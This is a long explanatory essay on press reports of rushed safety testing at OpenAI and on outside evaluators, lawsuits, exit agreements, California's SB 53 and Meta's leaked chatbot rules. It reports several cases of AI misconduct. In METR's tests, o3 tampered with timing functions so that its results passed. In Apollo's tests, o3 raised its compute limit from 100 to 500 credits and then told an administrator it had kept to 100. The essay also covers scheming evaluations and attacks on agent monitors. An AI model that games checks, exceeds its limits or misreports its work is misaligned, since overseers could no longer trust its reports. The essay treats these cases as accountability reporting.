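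OpenAI called its thresholds "speculative" and defined the four persuasion levels without numbers, so an outsider who saw a persuasion experiment's results could not have worked out which level they implied. The company applied the same deployment rule to later models, one of which also scored "medium" for persuasion in OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*.

### The disputed persuasion result

According to Fortune's source, OpenAI had not fully completed or verified its safety tests by launch day, but the safety team had made a preliminary judgment that GPT-4o was safe to release. A safety researcher later found that the model seemed to exceed the company's threshold for persuasion and told colleagues that it might rate "high".

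OpenAI gave Fortune a fuller answer than it had given on most such stories. It disagreed with many of the article's characterisations and denied this one, saying that only its internal safety and readiness processes determined when it released a model. It said it had "followed a deliberate and empirical safety process" for GPT-4o and had found the model safe to deploy, with a "medium" rating for persuasion. It attributed the higher ratings after the launch to a methodological flaw in those tests and said they did not reflect the model's actual risk. It added that hundreds of millions of people had since used GPT-4o safely, which gave the company "confidence in its risk assessment".

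In this denial, OpenAI confirmed that the higher ratings existed, which only unnamed people had reported until then. The disagreement was now about whether the tests behind those ratings were sound.

There are decent reasons to believe OpenAI about the flaw. A "High" rating meant that a model could persuade as well as someone able to sway a whole country, and little in GPT-4o's published results suggests anything close to that. When one experiment gives a far more dramatic result than the others, the most likely explanation is often a mistake in the experiment.

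But OpenAI did not describe the flaw or publish the tests. It also had a strong reason to look for a flaw, because accepting the result would have meant adding safeguards to its main product or withdrawing it. Researchers tend to examine unwelcome results more closely than welcome ones. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it examined the original "medium" result as closely, and a team that had to finish in about a week would have had little time to do so.

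The argument from hundreds of millions of users is weak on this point because users wouldn't notice if a chatbot shifted their political opinions a little, and nobody else would without running a study.

OpenAI's claim about release timing is harder to accept. The preparedness representative had told the Post that he could see in April, before his team had the final model to test, that time would be tight. If readiness alone had determined the date, the company could have moved it. The date also fell one day before Google's event, which does not prove that OpenAI chose it for that reason but fits Fortune's account very well.

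### The system card of August 2024

OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) came out on 8 August, 87 days after the launch and a few weeks after the Post's story. The company kept the ratings it had announced in May. The Safety Advisory Group had recommended "borderline medium" for persuasion and "low" for everything else.

The "low" ratings look well founded. OpenAI gave GPT-4o 172 hacking exercises, with ten attempts at each. It solved 19% of the exercises at high-school level, none at college level and 1% at professional level. In 100 trials of whether it could copy itself and acquire resources without help, it never completed the whole task. To test for biological threats, OpenAI randomly assigned experts and novices to answer questions using the internet, GPT-4o, or a version of it trained not to refuse. Such tests need many people at fixed times, which fits the representative's account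 of booking evaluators in advance.

To test persuasion by text, OpenAI measured how much GPT-4o's articles and chatbot conversations changed people's opinions on selected political topics, and compared the results with those for articles by professional writers. GPT-4o was more persuasive than the professionals in three of twelve comparisons, though not overall. That was enough for it to "marginally cross" from low into medium risk.

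OpenAI did not explain what "exceeded" means, so it is unclear how impressive three out of twelve is. If it means only that the model's average effect was larger, a model as good as the professionals would be ahead about six times in twelve, so three is a poor score. If it means that the difference was too large to be chance, three is quite a strong result. Either way, matching a professional article some of the time roughly fits "medium" and is far from "high".

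OpenAI tested the voice version differently, on more than 3,800 people in American states without close Senate races. Audio clips from the model shifted opinions 78% as much as clips recorded by humans, and conversations with it shifted them 65% as much as conversations with people. The effects had almost disappeared a week later, and OpenAI rated voice "low". It said it had updated the study's methodology for voice but did not explain why. The change might be related to the flaw it later described to Fortune, though OpenAI does not connect them in the card. It also does not mention any higher ratings there. Fortune's source did not date those ratings, so they may have come after August.

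According to the card, more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries worked on successive versions of GPT-4o from early March to late June. They had been testing for about ten weeks when the model launched, and they continued for about six more. This supports Held's point that OpenAI did a lot of external testing, and it means the one-week figure cannot refer to all of the safety work. Most of the work remaining in June probably concerned voice, which OpenAI had not yet released. All four groups of testers worked with versions that produced audio, and the last group used the voice mode in the iPhone app.

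Two specialist organisations tested GPT-4o only after the text version was public. METR, which measures how well AI models carry out long tasks by themselves, tried it on 77 such tasks, or 86 according to the PDF of OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). According to the PDF, METR found no significant increase over GPT-4. Apollo Research tested for the abilities needed for "scheming", or gaming overseers to achieve a goal, and judged catastrophic scheming unlikely. These results are reassuring, but they could not have influenced the decision to launch. The U.S. senators who wrote to Altman about computing power that July also asked whether he let independent experts test OpenAI's systems before release.

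OpenAI's only comment on the schedule in the card is that it evaluated the model throughout training and development, "including a final sweep before model launch". It did not say how long the sweep took. The sweep was most likely the week that the Post described. If so, the critics and the company were describing the same process, but the critics complained about the last stage, when testers had the real product, while OpenAI pointed to the months of work on earlier versions.

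| Claim | Source | Company's answer | Official documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final tests took one week | Three unnamed people and an unnamed representative, in the Sun Journal reprint | Representative confirmed it and called the time sufficient | "Final sweep" before launch, length not given |
| Party invitations preceded the tests | The Post, from its own reporting | No specific reply | Nothing |
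| Teams had nine days and worked 20-hour days | One person quoted by Kahn and colleagues, who also reported wider confirmation | General disagreement, no other figure | Nothing |
| Murati refused more time | The same person | No specific reply | Nothing |
| Google's event set the date | Fortune's sources | Only internal safety and readiness processes set dates | Launch on 13 May, the day before the event |
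| Tests were unfinished or unchecked at launch | Fortune's source | Process was "deliberate and empirical" | Scorecard dated 8 May; METR and Apollo tested later |
| Persuasion might rate "high" | Fortune's source | Higher ratings came from a flawed test | "Medium", with 3 of 12 comparisons above human writers |

### Rushed, unfinished, or unsafe

People who retell the story often conflate three claims for which the evidence is very different: that OpenAI rushed the tests, that it did not finish them, and that it released an unsafe model.

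OpenAI rushed the final tests. The critics and the preparedness representative agree on this, and Held's promise of more time in future would make little sense otherwise. But the company may not have broken any rule by doing so, because the framework sets no minimum time for testing a model, and a week of tests could formally satisfy it.

It is less clear that the tests were unfinished. The representative said his team completed them, whereas Fortune's source said they were "not entirely concluded or verified". Both may be right if the team ran every planned test but did not have time to check the results properly. The advisory group's limited time for analysis is consistent with this explanation. An argument after launch about whether a persuasion test was flawed is also what one would expect if the company had little time to check its methods beforehand. The outside evaluations by METR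 and Apollo were certainly missing at launch, but the framework let the advisory group and the company's leaders decide when outside audits took place.

The reports contain very little evidence that GPT-4o was unsafe by the framework's standards. Its results on hacking and autonomy were far below anything catastrophic, and METR and Apollo found nothing alarming afterwards. Persuasion is the only category in doubt, and even there the published figures are near the bottom of "medium". The employees who complained to the Post had expected the model to pass.

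The insiders' complaint was about the testing process, so it does not depend on whether the model turned out badly. A company can rush its checks without causing harm when the model has weak abilities, as this one did. Rushing becomes more dangerous as models improve, and Fortune's sources made similar complaints about o1, which OpenAI released that September.

### What the lawsuits took from the story

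In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT, used the reports in a lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), they alleged in their complaint that Altman had moved up GPT-4o's launch to compete with Google and that this "made proper safety testing impossible". PPC Land noted that, according to the complaint, the date was chosen because it was one day before Google's launch.

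The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, went further in a post that Gizmodo quoted, saying he expected to show a jury that OpenAI's own safety team had objected to the release and that Ilya Sutskever had quit over it. The claim about Sutskever is questionable because he had been absent since the board crisis and would have had to follow the GPT-4o tests from outside the office. But he announced his departure the day after the launch, so the launch may have influenced him.

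In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, the family also sued up to ten "John Doe" employees. The lawyers allege that these people shortened the tests, broke established protocols and overrode recommendations to delay the launch, but state that their names are "presently unknown". They make all claims beyond the family's own experience "upon information and belief", the usual wording for claims that a plaintiff believes but has not yet proved. If Fortune's source was right that Murati refused a delay, she is the obvious person to name. The lawyers' use of placeholders suggests they did not yet have internal records showing who had decided what.

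Two complaints from June 2026 rely on the Post more openly. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) repeats the remark about the after-party and introduces it with "An employee later revealed". Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) says the employee "admitted" it. The Post attributed the remark to one of its three people familiar with the matter. That person may well have been an employee, but the Post did not say so, and a jury could easily read "admitted" as a confession by someone speaking for the company.

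The lawyers also write in both complaints that Altman "personally overruled" his safety team and compressed "months of safety testing" into a single week. The Post and Fortune reported neither claim. Fortune's source said it was Murati who refused extra time. Nobody in either story claimed that OpenAI had planned months of final tests, and the system card shows that outside testers were at work from March. The lawyers may have other evidence, but they cite none in the opening summaries where they make these claims. If they don't, the claims are a stronger version of the old reports, and the quotation that appears in a newspaper and both lawsuits still comes from only one source.

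Even if the families proved that OpenAI rushed the testing, they would still have to show that the rush contributed to the harm. Their cases concern emotional dependence and ChatGPT's replies to people in crisis, and none of the framework's four categories covers either, so another month of tests for bioweapons and hacking would have found nothing relevant. Outside the framework, OpenAI's external testers did cover self-harm, and in the system card the company described users who seemed to be forming bonds with the model, one of whom wrote "This is our last day together". It considered these cases apparently benign and said it would study them further. More time might have helped if OpenAI had spent it testing how the model handled long conversations with vulnerable people.

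The model also changed after May 2024, so the version Lines used was not quite the one testers had examined in that hurried week. Tech Justice Law describes updates in November 2024 and January 2025, before Lines became seriously ill. A later Journal report, excerpted by ziyunli in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, said that OpenAI had trained the model partly on which of two responses users preferred, a method that could reward replies for being pleasant.

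The Raines' lawyers have a more direct argument that does not rely on unnamed sources. They allege that on 8 May 2024, the date on the scorecard, OpenAI dropped a rule that ChatGPT should refuse to discuss self-harm and instead instructed it to stay in the conversation. If OpenAI's written instructions from before and after that date confirm this, a court can compare the two texts without deciding whether a week of testing was enough.

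## Staff and outside testers on the time allowed for later models

The Fortune story about GPT-4o's hurried tests also described a dispute over OpenAI's next major model, o1, which the company unveiled on 12 September 2024. One source said staff had objected to the release and lost the argument. Six months later, eight people told the Financial Times that OpenAI had cut the time for safety evaluations from months to days. Some of them worked for outside organisations that test models before release. This makes their claim easier to check, because several such organisations publish findings under their own names.

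### The objections to o1

OpenAI trained o1 to work through a problem in a long chain of reasoning before answering. Kahn and colleagues took most of their account of its release from one person "familiar with the matter". According to that person, Altman wanted to release o1 as a product almost as soon as its training finished, largely to convince investors that OpenAI still led the field. The company was then trying to raise as much as $7 billion. Many teams under Murati thought o1 was not ready and not really a product yet, but someone above them overruled their objections.

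"Not ready" could mean unsafe or unfinished. According to the source, only "some" staff thought o1 was not safe enough to release, while the many teams who objected seem to have been worried mainly about the product. Incomplete post-training could contribute to both problems, because this stage adjusts a trained model to make its answers more helpful and safer. OpenAI's post-training team normally finishes before a launch, but it was still refining o1 in October. However, OpenAI had so far released only a less capable preview and a "mini" version, so some of this work may have been ordinary preparation for the full model.

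Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI cofounder, gave the story a little support under his own name, writing on X that he and Barret Zoph, who ran post-training, had had "a fierce conflict about compute for what later became o1". His post confirms that there was bad feeling earlier in the project, but he did not mention safety or the release date.

OpenAI responded through two members of its board's safety committee, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Paul Nakasone, a former director of the U.S. National Security Agency. They said the release showed "rigorous evaluations and safety mitigations" at every step and that OpenAI had delivered o1 safely. Their statement is better evidence than one from a press office because they are named and have a duty to oversee safety. However, a company can test a model rigorously and still overrule people who want more time, and the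 parts of the statement that Fortune printed don't address whether staff objected or whether the committee heard about it.

METR tested o1-preview and o1-mini on its own tasks in autonomy and AI research. It found them no more capable than the best public models it had evaluated, but added that it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities", so it could not rule out that a more determined tester would find something alarming. These results give some support to Kolter and Nakasone on the outcome, but they don't help settle whether the staff had a fair hearing.

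### Eight people and "just days"

The Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) came out on 11 April 2025, shortly before OpenAI released a more advanced reasoning model, o3. Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) attributes the story to "eight people familiar with the matter", who said that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its models. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) describes all eight as OpenAI staff or third-party testers, which, if correct, means they were closer to the work than "familiar with the matter" necessarily implies.

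One person involved in testing o3 said, "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important", and called the new approach "a recipe for disaster". Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* quotes both remarks. For comparison, it reports that testers had up to six months with GPT-4, and that some of the model's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

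The claim about GPT-4 is consistent with OpenAI's system card, which gives seven months between the model's training and release. But GPT-4's launch was unusually slow, and the final tests of GPT-4o took only about a week in May 2024, so the drop from months to days had happened about eleven months before the Financial Times reported it. The comparison may also be between a whole testing period and the last stage of one, since testers may work on early versions of a model long before the company has a final one.

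The reports on later models added a new kind of source, outside testers, who know when the company gave them access, which version it supplied and when it wanted results. Their accounts are more independent of one another than employees' accounts. If four organisations each say they had less than a week (an invented example), they are reporting four separate events, whereas four employees may all be repeating one manager's remark. But a tester sees only its own access, so its complaint is strong evidence about outside testing and much weaker evidence about the total effort. OpenAI's staff might have spent weeks on the same model beforehand, or run thousands of automated checks overnight, and the tester would have no way of knowing.

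Employees can see more of that effort, though most of them probably work on one kind of test. The Financial Times's eight sources included both employees and outside testers, which helps, but the published summaries don't give the number in each group. If seven were outsiders, the story would mostly concern their access, whereas if seven were staff, it would show more about OpenAI's own process.

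Outside testers have mixed motives too. They need the company's permission to test the next model, so they have good reason to keep quiet or at least stay anonymous. But they also want longer access next time, and a newspaper story about short deadlines might help them get it.

### Early versions and released ones

Some of the criticism concerned which version of a model people tested rather than how long they had. During training, developers save copies of a model, known as checkpoints. Testers can start early on a checkpoint, but the company may keep training the model afterwards. That training can add abilities or change which requests the model refuses, so a reassuring result applies to the released version only if it is nearly the same as the checkpoint. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, a former technical employee called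 it bad practice to test checkpoints instead of final models, and OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

An outsider can check that assurance only by testing both versions. In one public case the gap between versions was large, although the test was not a safety test. In December 2024 ARC Prize, which runs a benchmark of abstract puzzles, tested a model called o3-preview. It scored 76% with limited computing power and 88% with much more. After releasing o3 in April, OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the public model was different from the one tested. The two were four months apart, so this does not show that the checkpoints safety testers received shortly before launch differed as much from the final model. But a result for "o3" is hard to interpret unless the tester specifies the version.

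The sources also complained about OpenAI's use of fine-tuning, which means training a model further on specialised data, in its safety tests. An attacker might fine-tune a model on biology texts to get better help with a weapon, and OpenAI had committed to testing for this by fine-tuning models itself. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. The Decoder adds that OpenAI's safety report on its o3-mini model included a result in which a fine-tuned GPT-4o solved one biological task, but no such results for newer models. Readers can check this complaint against published documents instead of relying on people's memories of the testing schedule.

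OpenAI mostly defended the shorter schedule rather than denying it. It said automated tests had made the work more efficient, and Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had balanced speed and thoroughness well. On fine-tuning, OpenAI answered that no standard requires the method, and that the company follows best practice and documents what it does.

Automation partly answers the complaint about testing time, because a company that has written a thousand test questions can put them to each new model in hours. But such tests cover dangers somebody has already thought of, and GPT-4's testers took two months to find some of that model's dangers. Automation inside OpenAI also gives no extra time to an outside group with its own methods. The reply on fine-tuning does not contradict the complaint about it, since a company can accurately document that it has not run a test.

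### What the named testers of o3 reported

OpenAI released o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, five days after the story. OpenAI wrote in its *o3 and o4-mini System Card* that METR's evaluation "spanned 15 days". That is about a twelfth of the six months allowed for GPT-4, which supports the sources' account of a general trend toward shorter testing. It is also more than twice the "less than a week" that some testers received according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, though both figures could be right for different testers.

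According to the card, outside assessors received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. But OpenAI says METR spent its 15 days on "earlier checkpoints" and does not say when the launch candidates arrived, so METR may have had much less than 15 days with a final version. OpenAI also shared only some of its internal test results with METR.

TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time* quotes METR as saying that it evaluated o3 "in a relatively short time" and with only simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. METR expected that more effort would have produced higher scores. Its results were therefore closer to a minimum than to a full measure of what o3 could do, which is a serious limitation in a test for dangerous capabilities. METR also said that testing capabilities before release was "not a sufficient risk management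 strategy by itself".

A short test can still find a lot. METR estimated that o3 could succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person about an hour and a half. It also caught the model cheating in roughly 1% of attempts. In one exercise that required o3 to make a calculation run faster on a graphics chip, the model successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs. For example, it altered the timing functions so that they recorded an implausibly fast result.

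Apollo Research, which tested o3 for deception, found that the model sometimes broke a rule and then lied about it. When told to work within 100 computing credits, it raised the limit to 500 and later told an administrator that it had kept to the original amount. Apollo thought such scheming was unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. Pattern Labs, a security company, gave o3 hacking challenges, and it solved 16 of 19 easy ones, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. OpenAI did not say how long either organisation's tests took, so these results cannot confirm or contradict the claim about days of testing.

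OpenAI's card also summarizes METR's view that tests of a fully trained model support only limited assurances, and that stronger ones may require testing during development. METR thus saw value in access to early checkpoints, while the former employee objected to it. The two positions are compatible if testers also examine the final model.

### Named reviewers in 2026

Deadlines before a launch are short partly because safety tests are tied to launches. METR (2026) now thinks that regular assessments of a whole company are more promising than testing one model at release. It tried this in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which ran from 16 February to 16 March, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The pilot assessed the risk from AI agents that the companies used internally. Four weeks is not long for four companies, but no product announcement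 set the deadline. The drawback is that a company could release a new model between assessments.

Testing before release has continued. OpenAI gave outside groups early checkpoints of GPT-5 so they could examine matters such as scheming, hacking and planning laboratory work.

The best example of outside scrutiny by named people concerns Anthropic. On 14 August 2026 the company published a report on the risks of its models up to 15 July. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* noted that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (AI systems having aims their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed that a METR employee had spent three weeks attacking its system for monitoring AI agents and had found several new weaknesses, some of which the company had since fixed.

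On 20 October, METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They drew on Anthropic's internal version, which contained examples withheld from the public. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The withheld examples also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

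No unnamed tester of o3 could have established that last point, because it required comparing a company's public statements with its internal ones. The reviewers could also weigh Anthropic's whole argument, whereas a tester with a few days' access to a model learns only about that model. Readers also know the terms of the review, which Jurkovic and colleagues described as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments.

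A named reviewer can also get a company to change its documents. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report. It agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic then planned changes to the public version, and METR published both its original review and an updated one.

Deeper access has brought more secrecy. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some information would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six people work in Anthropic's offices under this arrangement, and the company can still require some redactions.

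METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR had secured the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted.

The same work shows that a reviewer can still reveal a lot. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that in the private version the company put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure "plausible". METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's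 Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk had been low but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold. The public wording was accurate if the central estimate was right, but it hid how close to a factor of 2 the company thought it was.

Two critics doubt that such arrangements are enough. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, so an auditor has little to verify in the ordinary sense. Outside experts therefore need to see the evidence and argue about it. The heavy redactions six weeks later strengthened this objection, since readers had to take METR's judgement largely on trust.

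In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers "No", arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke its access. METR has disclosed that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. These are good reasons to discount METR's agreement with Anthropic somewhat, but weaker reasons to discount its criticisms, which went against both its friendships and its interest in keeping access. Readers can adjust for these ties because METR disclosed them, but they know nothing about the friendships or employers of the eight people who spoke to the Financial Times.

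Those eight had advantages of their own. OpenAI had no veto over what they told a reporter, so they could describe the pressure on testers in words a company might have tried to soften. They spoke five days before o3 came out, early enough to matter, while METR's October review appeared 97 days after the end of the period it covered. They could also complain about the schedule, which a reviewer working from a company's risk report may never see.

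Companies could make such complaints much easier to check by publishing when each outside tester had access and which versions it received. OpenAI reported how long METR worked on o3 but not how long Apollo and Pattern Labs did, which would have taken two more lines.

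## Stories that rest on internal documents

The eight people who spoke to the Financial Times could offer only their memories and opinions. A source who hands over a contract, a rulebook or notes gives the reporter something to quote and to show the company. The company can dispute what the document means or call it out of date, but it can hardly deny that the document exists, because the reporter could print it.

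Readers still see only what the source chose to pass on, and how much this matters depends on the document. OpenAI gave much the same exit contract to everyone who left, so one copy is good evidence about hundreds of people. An employee's private notes, like an interview, give one person's side of an event, though they are more reliable than memory because the employee wrote them soon afterward.

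### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024, the day Jan Leike explained his resignation, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that she had seen OpenAI's exit agreement and that its non-disparagement clause bound former staff for life (*ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*).

The ban on mentioning the clause had helped keep it secret. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left because he no longer trusted OpenAI to act responsibly as it approached human-level AI, refused to sign. According to AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, he wrote that he wanted to keep his "ability to criticize the company in the future", though he was not sure what he would say. He was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining. He also confirmed publicly that refusing meant giving up equity that would probably have been worth a lot.

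Piper's second story, published by Vox on 22 May, drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents and reproduced the most important ones. They show how OpenAI pressured departing employees to sign a release of legal claims. Its separation letter told them to sign within 60 days if they wanted to keep their vested units, the equity they had already earned. A contract normally gives each side something of value in return for its promise, but OpenAI required lifelong silence from employees and promised only to let them keep equity that was already theirs.

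In two cases Piper reviewed, the papers expired after seven days. One employee asked for another week and was told the signature was due within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks, and a company representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity", adding, "we're just doing things by the book".

One former employee refused the first version and sought legal advice. OpenAI then made a different threat, writing that unless he signed, he could not take part in future tender offers, the occasional sales at which employees of a private company can sell their shares. OpenAI's shares had no public market, so someone shut out of every tender offer could own millions of dollars in equity and be unable to sell any of it.

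This second threat makes OpenAI's first public reply look carefully worded. After Piper's first story, a spokesperson told her that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Her sources took this as a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality." The statement about cancelling equity would still be true if OpenAI barred a former employee from selling. When Piper later asked about tender offers, the company said former staff had always been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work". That would reassure someone who had joined a competitor but not someone who had refused to sign.

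Lawyers disagreed about how unusual this was. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Piper that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". In *OpenAI fallout* (2024), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz described talking to someone who drafts such agreements for a living. That person at first defended most of OpenAI's conduct as standard practice, but thought a seven-day deadline was highly unusual and wrong.

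### What the executives knew

Altman apologised on 18 May, the day after the first story, and wrote of the equity provision, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Piper's documents cast doubt on his claim not to have known, though they are stronger evidence against some executives than others.

Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed the separation letter. The threat to equity was in plain language in that letter, which listed what people had to sign, so it is hard to believe that he did not know about it. In a message to staff that leaked to Vox, he wrote that the provision dated from 2019, that "the team did catch this ~month ago", and that the delay was his fault. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI said it had noticed the problem earlier, in February. Piper obtained a set of the papers dated 29 April and signed by Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, so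 on either timeline the company kept using them after it knew about the problem.

The incorporation documents of the company that handles OpenAI's equity, dated 10 April 2023, let OpenAI reduce to zero the vested equity of anyone it dismissed and decide who could sell in tender offers. They also contained the 60-day condition. Piper found three signatures on the signature page, all of them Altman's.

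Gizmodo took the documents to suggest that Altman had known about the clauses. They make it less likely that he was unaware of them, but chief executives often sign long legal papers on their lawyers' advice without reading every clause. His signature proves that he was responsible for the text, which he had already more or less admitted. Only something like an email between him and the lawyers who drafted the text could show that he understood it. OpenAI did not directly answer when Vox asked how the clauses could have been included without his knowledge.

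### From the apology to the regulator

Altman, Kwon and Lightcap took questions about the agreements at a staff meeting on the day of the second story, according to one unnamed person quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The next day OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was releasing most of them from the clause and removing it from its standard exit papers.

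The release did not cover anyone whose non-disparagement clause was "mutual", meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. Mowshowitz suspected that some senior people who left had negotiated such terms. He also doubted that the message was legally binding, and noted that it did not mention tender offers.

Some former OpenAI employees did not know whether they could say that the company had released them from their promise not to criticise it. One of them explained in a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that his release apparently did not cover a second promise, to keep the first one secret. He wrote to the human resources department and got permission to mention it. Others may have stayed quiet for the same reason, which makes it difficult to count how many people the company released.

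Unnamed whistleblowers filed formal complaints about the agreements with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, in June and sent a letter to its chairman, Gary Gensler, on 1 July. Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements* (2024) reports that they asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's past agreements and review the company's efforts to fix them. SEC rules forbid companies to stop people from reporting possible violations to the agency, which pays rewards for some reports.

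Senator Chuck Grassley's office gave the letter to both The Washington Post (*OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*) and the Associated Press (*OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*). The two reports therefore confirm that the letter existed but do not independently support the allegations in it. The whistleblowers' lawyer, Stephen Kohn, told the Post that the SEC had responded, but the Post could not establish whether it had opened an investigation.

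Grassley (2024) then wrote to Altman. He asked for copies of the revised agreements, records of every request by an employee since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and details of any SEC investigations, all of which a company could provide in documents. Grassley was less exact about the hurried tests of GPT-4o. He wrote that the Post had quoted "multiple employees" admitting that OpenAI "squeezed" and "skirted" its safety protocols, but it was the company's own representative who had used "squeezed", to describe the timing.

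### California's whistleblower law

California's legislators were already debating SB 1047, an AI safety bill, when Piper's stories came out. In June 2024, an Assembly committee recommended expanding the bill's whistleblower protections, and legislators later did so. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) notes that the recommendation came shortly after Vox's reporting and an open letter from workers at OpenAI and Google. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but in September 2025 he signed a narrower one, SB 53.

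The California Legislature's (2025) analysis of SB 53 describes a ban on company rules and contracts that stop employees from reporting certain dangers to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* sets out who can report what. Employees whose job involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents can report a catastrophic danger even if nobody has broken a law. A danger is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Any employee can report a violation of SB 53, such as a materially false statement by a company about catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give staff an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell the board every quarter what was reported.

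The false-statement rule could matter a good deal because it gives insiders a protected way to challenge what their employer publishes about safety. But most complaints that reached the press in 2024 would not fit the law well. A superalignment researcher who could not get enough chips, or a tester who had a week to test GPT-4o, would have struggled to point to a specific danger on the scale the law requires.

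California's AI law also does not protect someone who goes to a reporter. Luskin (2025) observes in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that the law bars restrictive agreements only where they would block the disclosures it covers. An AI company could therefore probably still ask a departing employee never to criticise it in public, as OpenAI had done.

Industry groups had objected to the whistleblower provisions, arguing that existing law already covered AI workers and that "catastrophic risk" was too subjective a test. Legislators removed contractors from the protections in a late amendment. LawAI notes that outside evaluators are not protected either, which leaves out people like the testers who complained about o3. In the San Francisco Public Press article *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, the bill's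 author, Senator Scott Wiener, said he could not recall the details of the late changes. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower, and the whistleblower can also sue for damages.

### Meta's rules for its chatbots

The document that leaked from Meta in 2025, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", was a rulebook of more than 200 pages. It set out which chatbot replies staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when they built and trained the company's AI products for Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. According to Salon (2025), Meta's legal, policy and engineering teams had approved it.

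Reuters reported on Meta's internal rules for its chatbots on 14 August. According to the version Dawn carried, *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025), the rules allowed chatbots to hold romantic or sensual conversations with a child, produce false medical information, and help users argue that Black people were less intelligent than white people. Meta rated as acceptable a sample reply in which the chatbot declared how much it treasured an eight-year-old's body. The rule on children did prohibit describing sexual acts during role-play, according to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*.

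Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. Computing's *Meta’s AI guidelines allowed chatbots to engage in sexualised chats with minors* reports that the company changed parts of it after Reuters raised concerns. Senator Edward Markey wrote to the company that it had not revised the rules until Reuters made them public. Reporters normally ask for comment before they publish, so the first edits may have come slightly earlier than he thought, but in both accounts Meta acted because of the reporters.

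Meta also argued that the document did not comply with its broader policies. This defence is weak because the rulebook that a chatbot's trainers work from will affect the chatbot more than a general policy that contradicts it. Three departments had approved the text, so Meta could not easily blame one careless employee.

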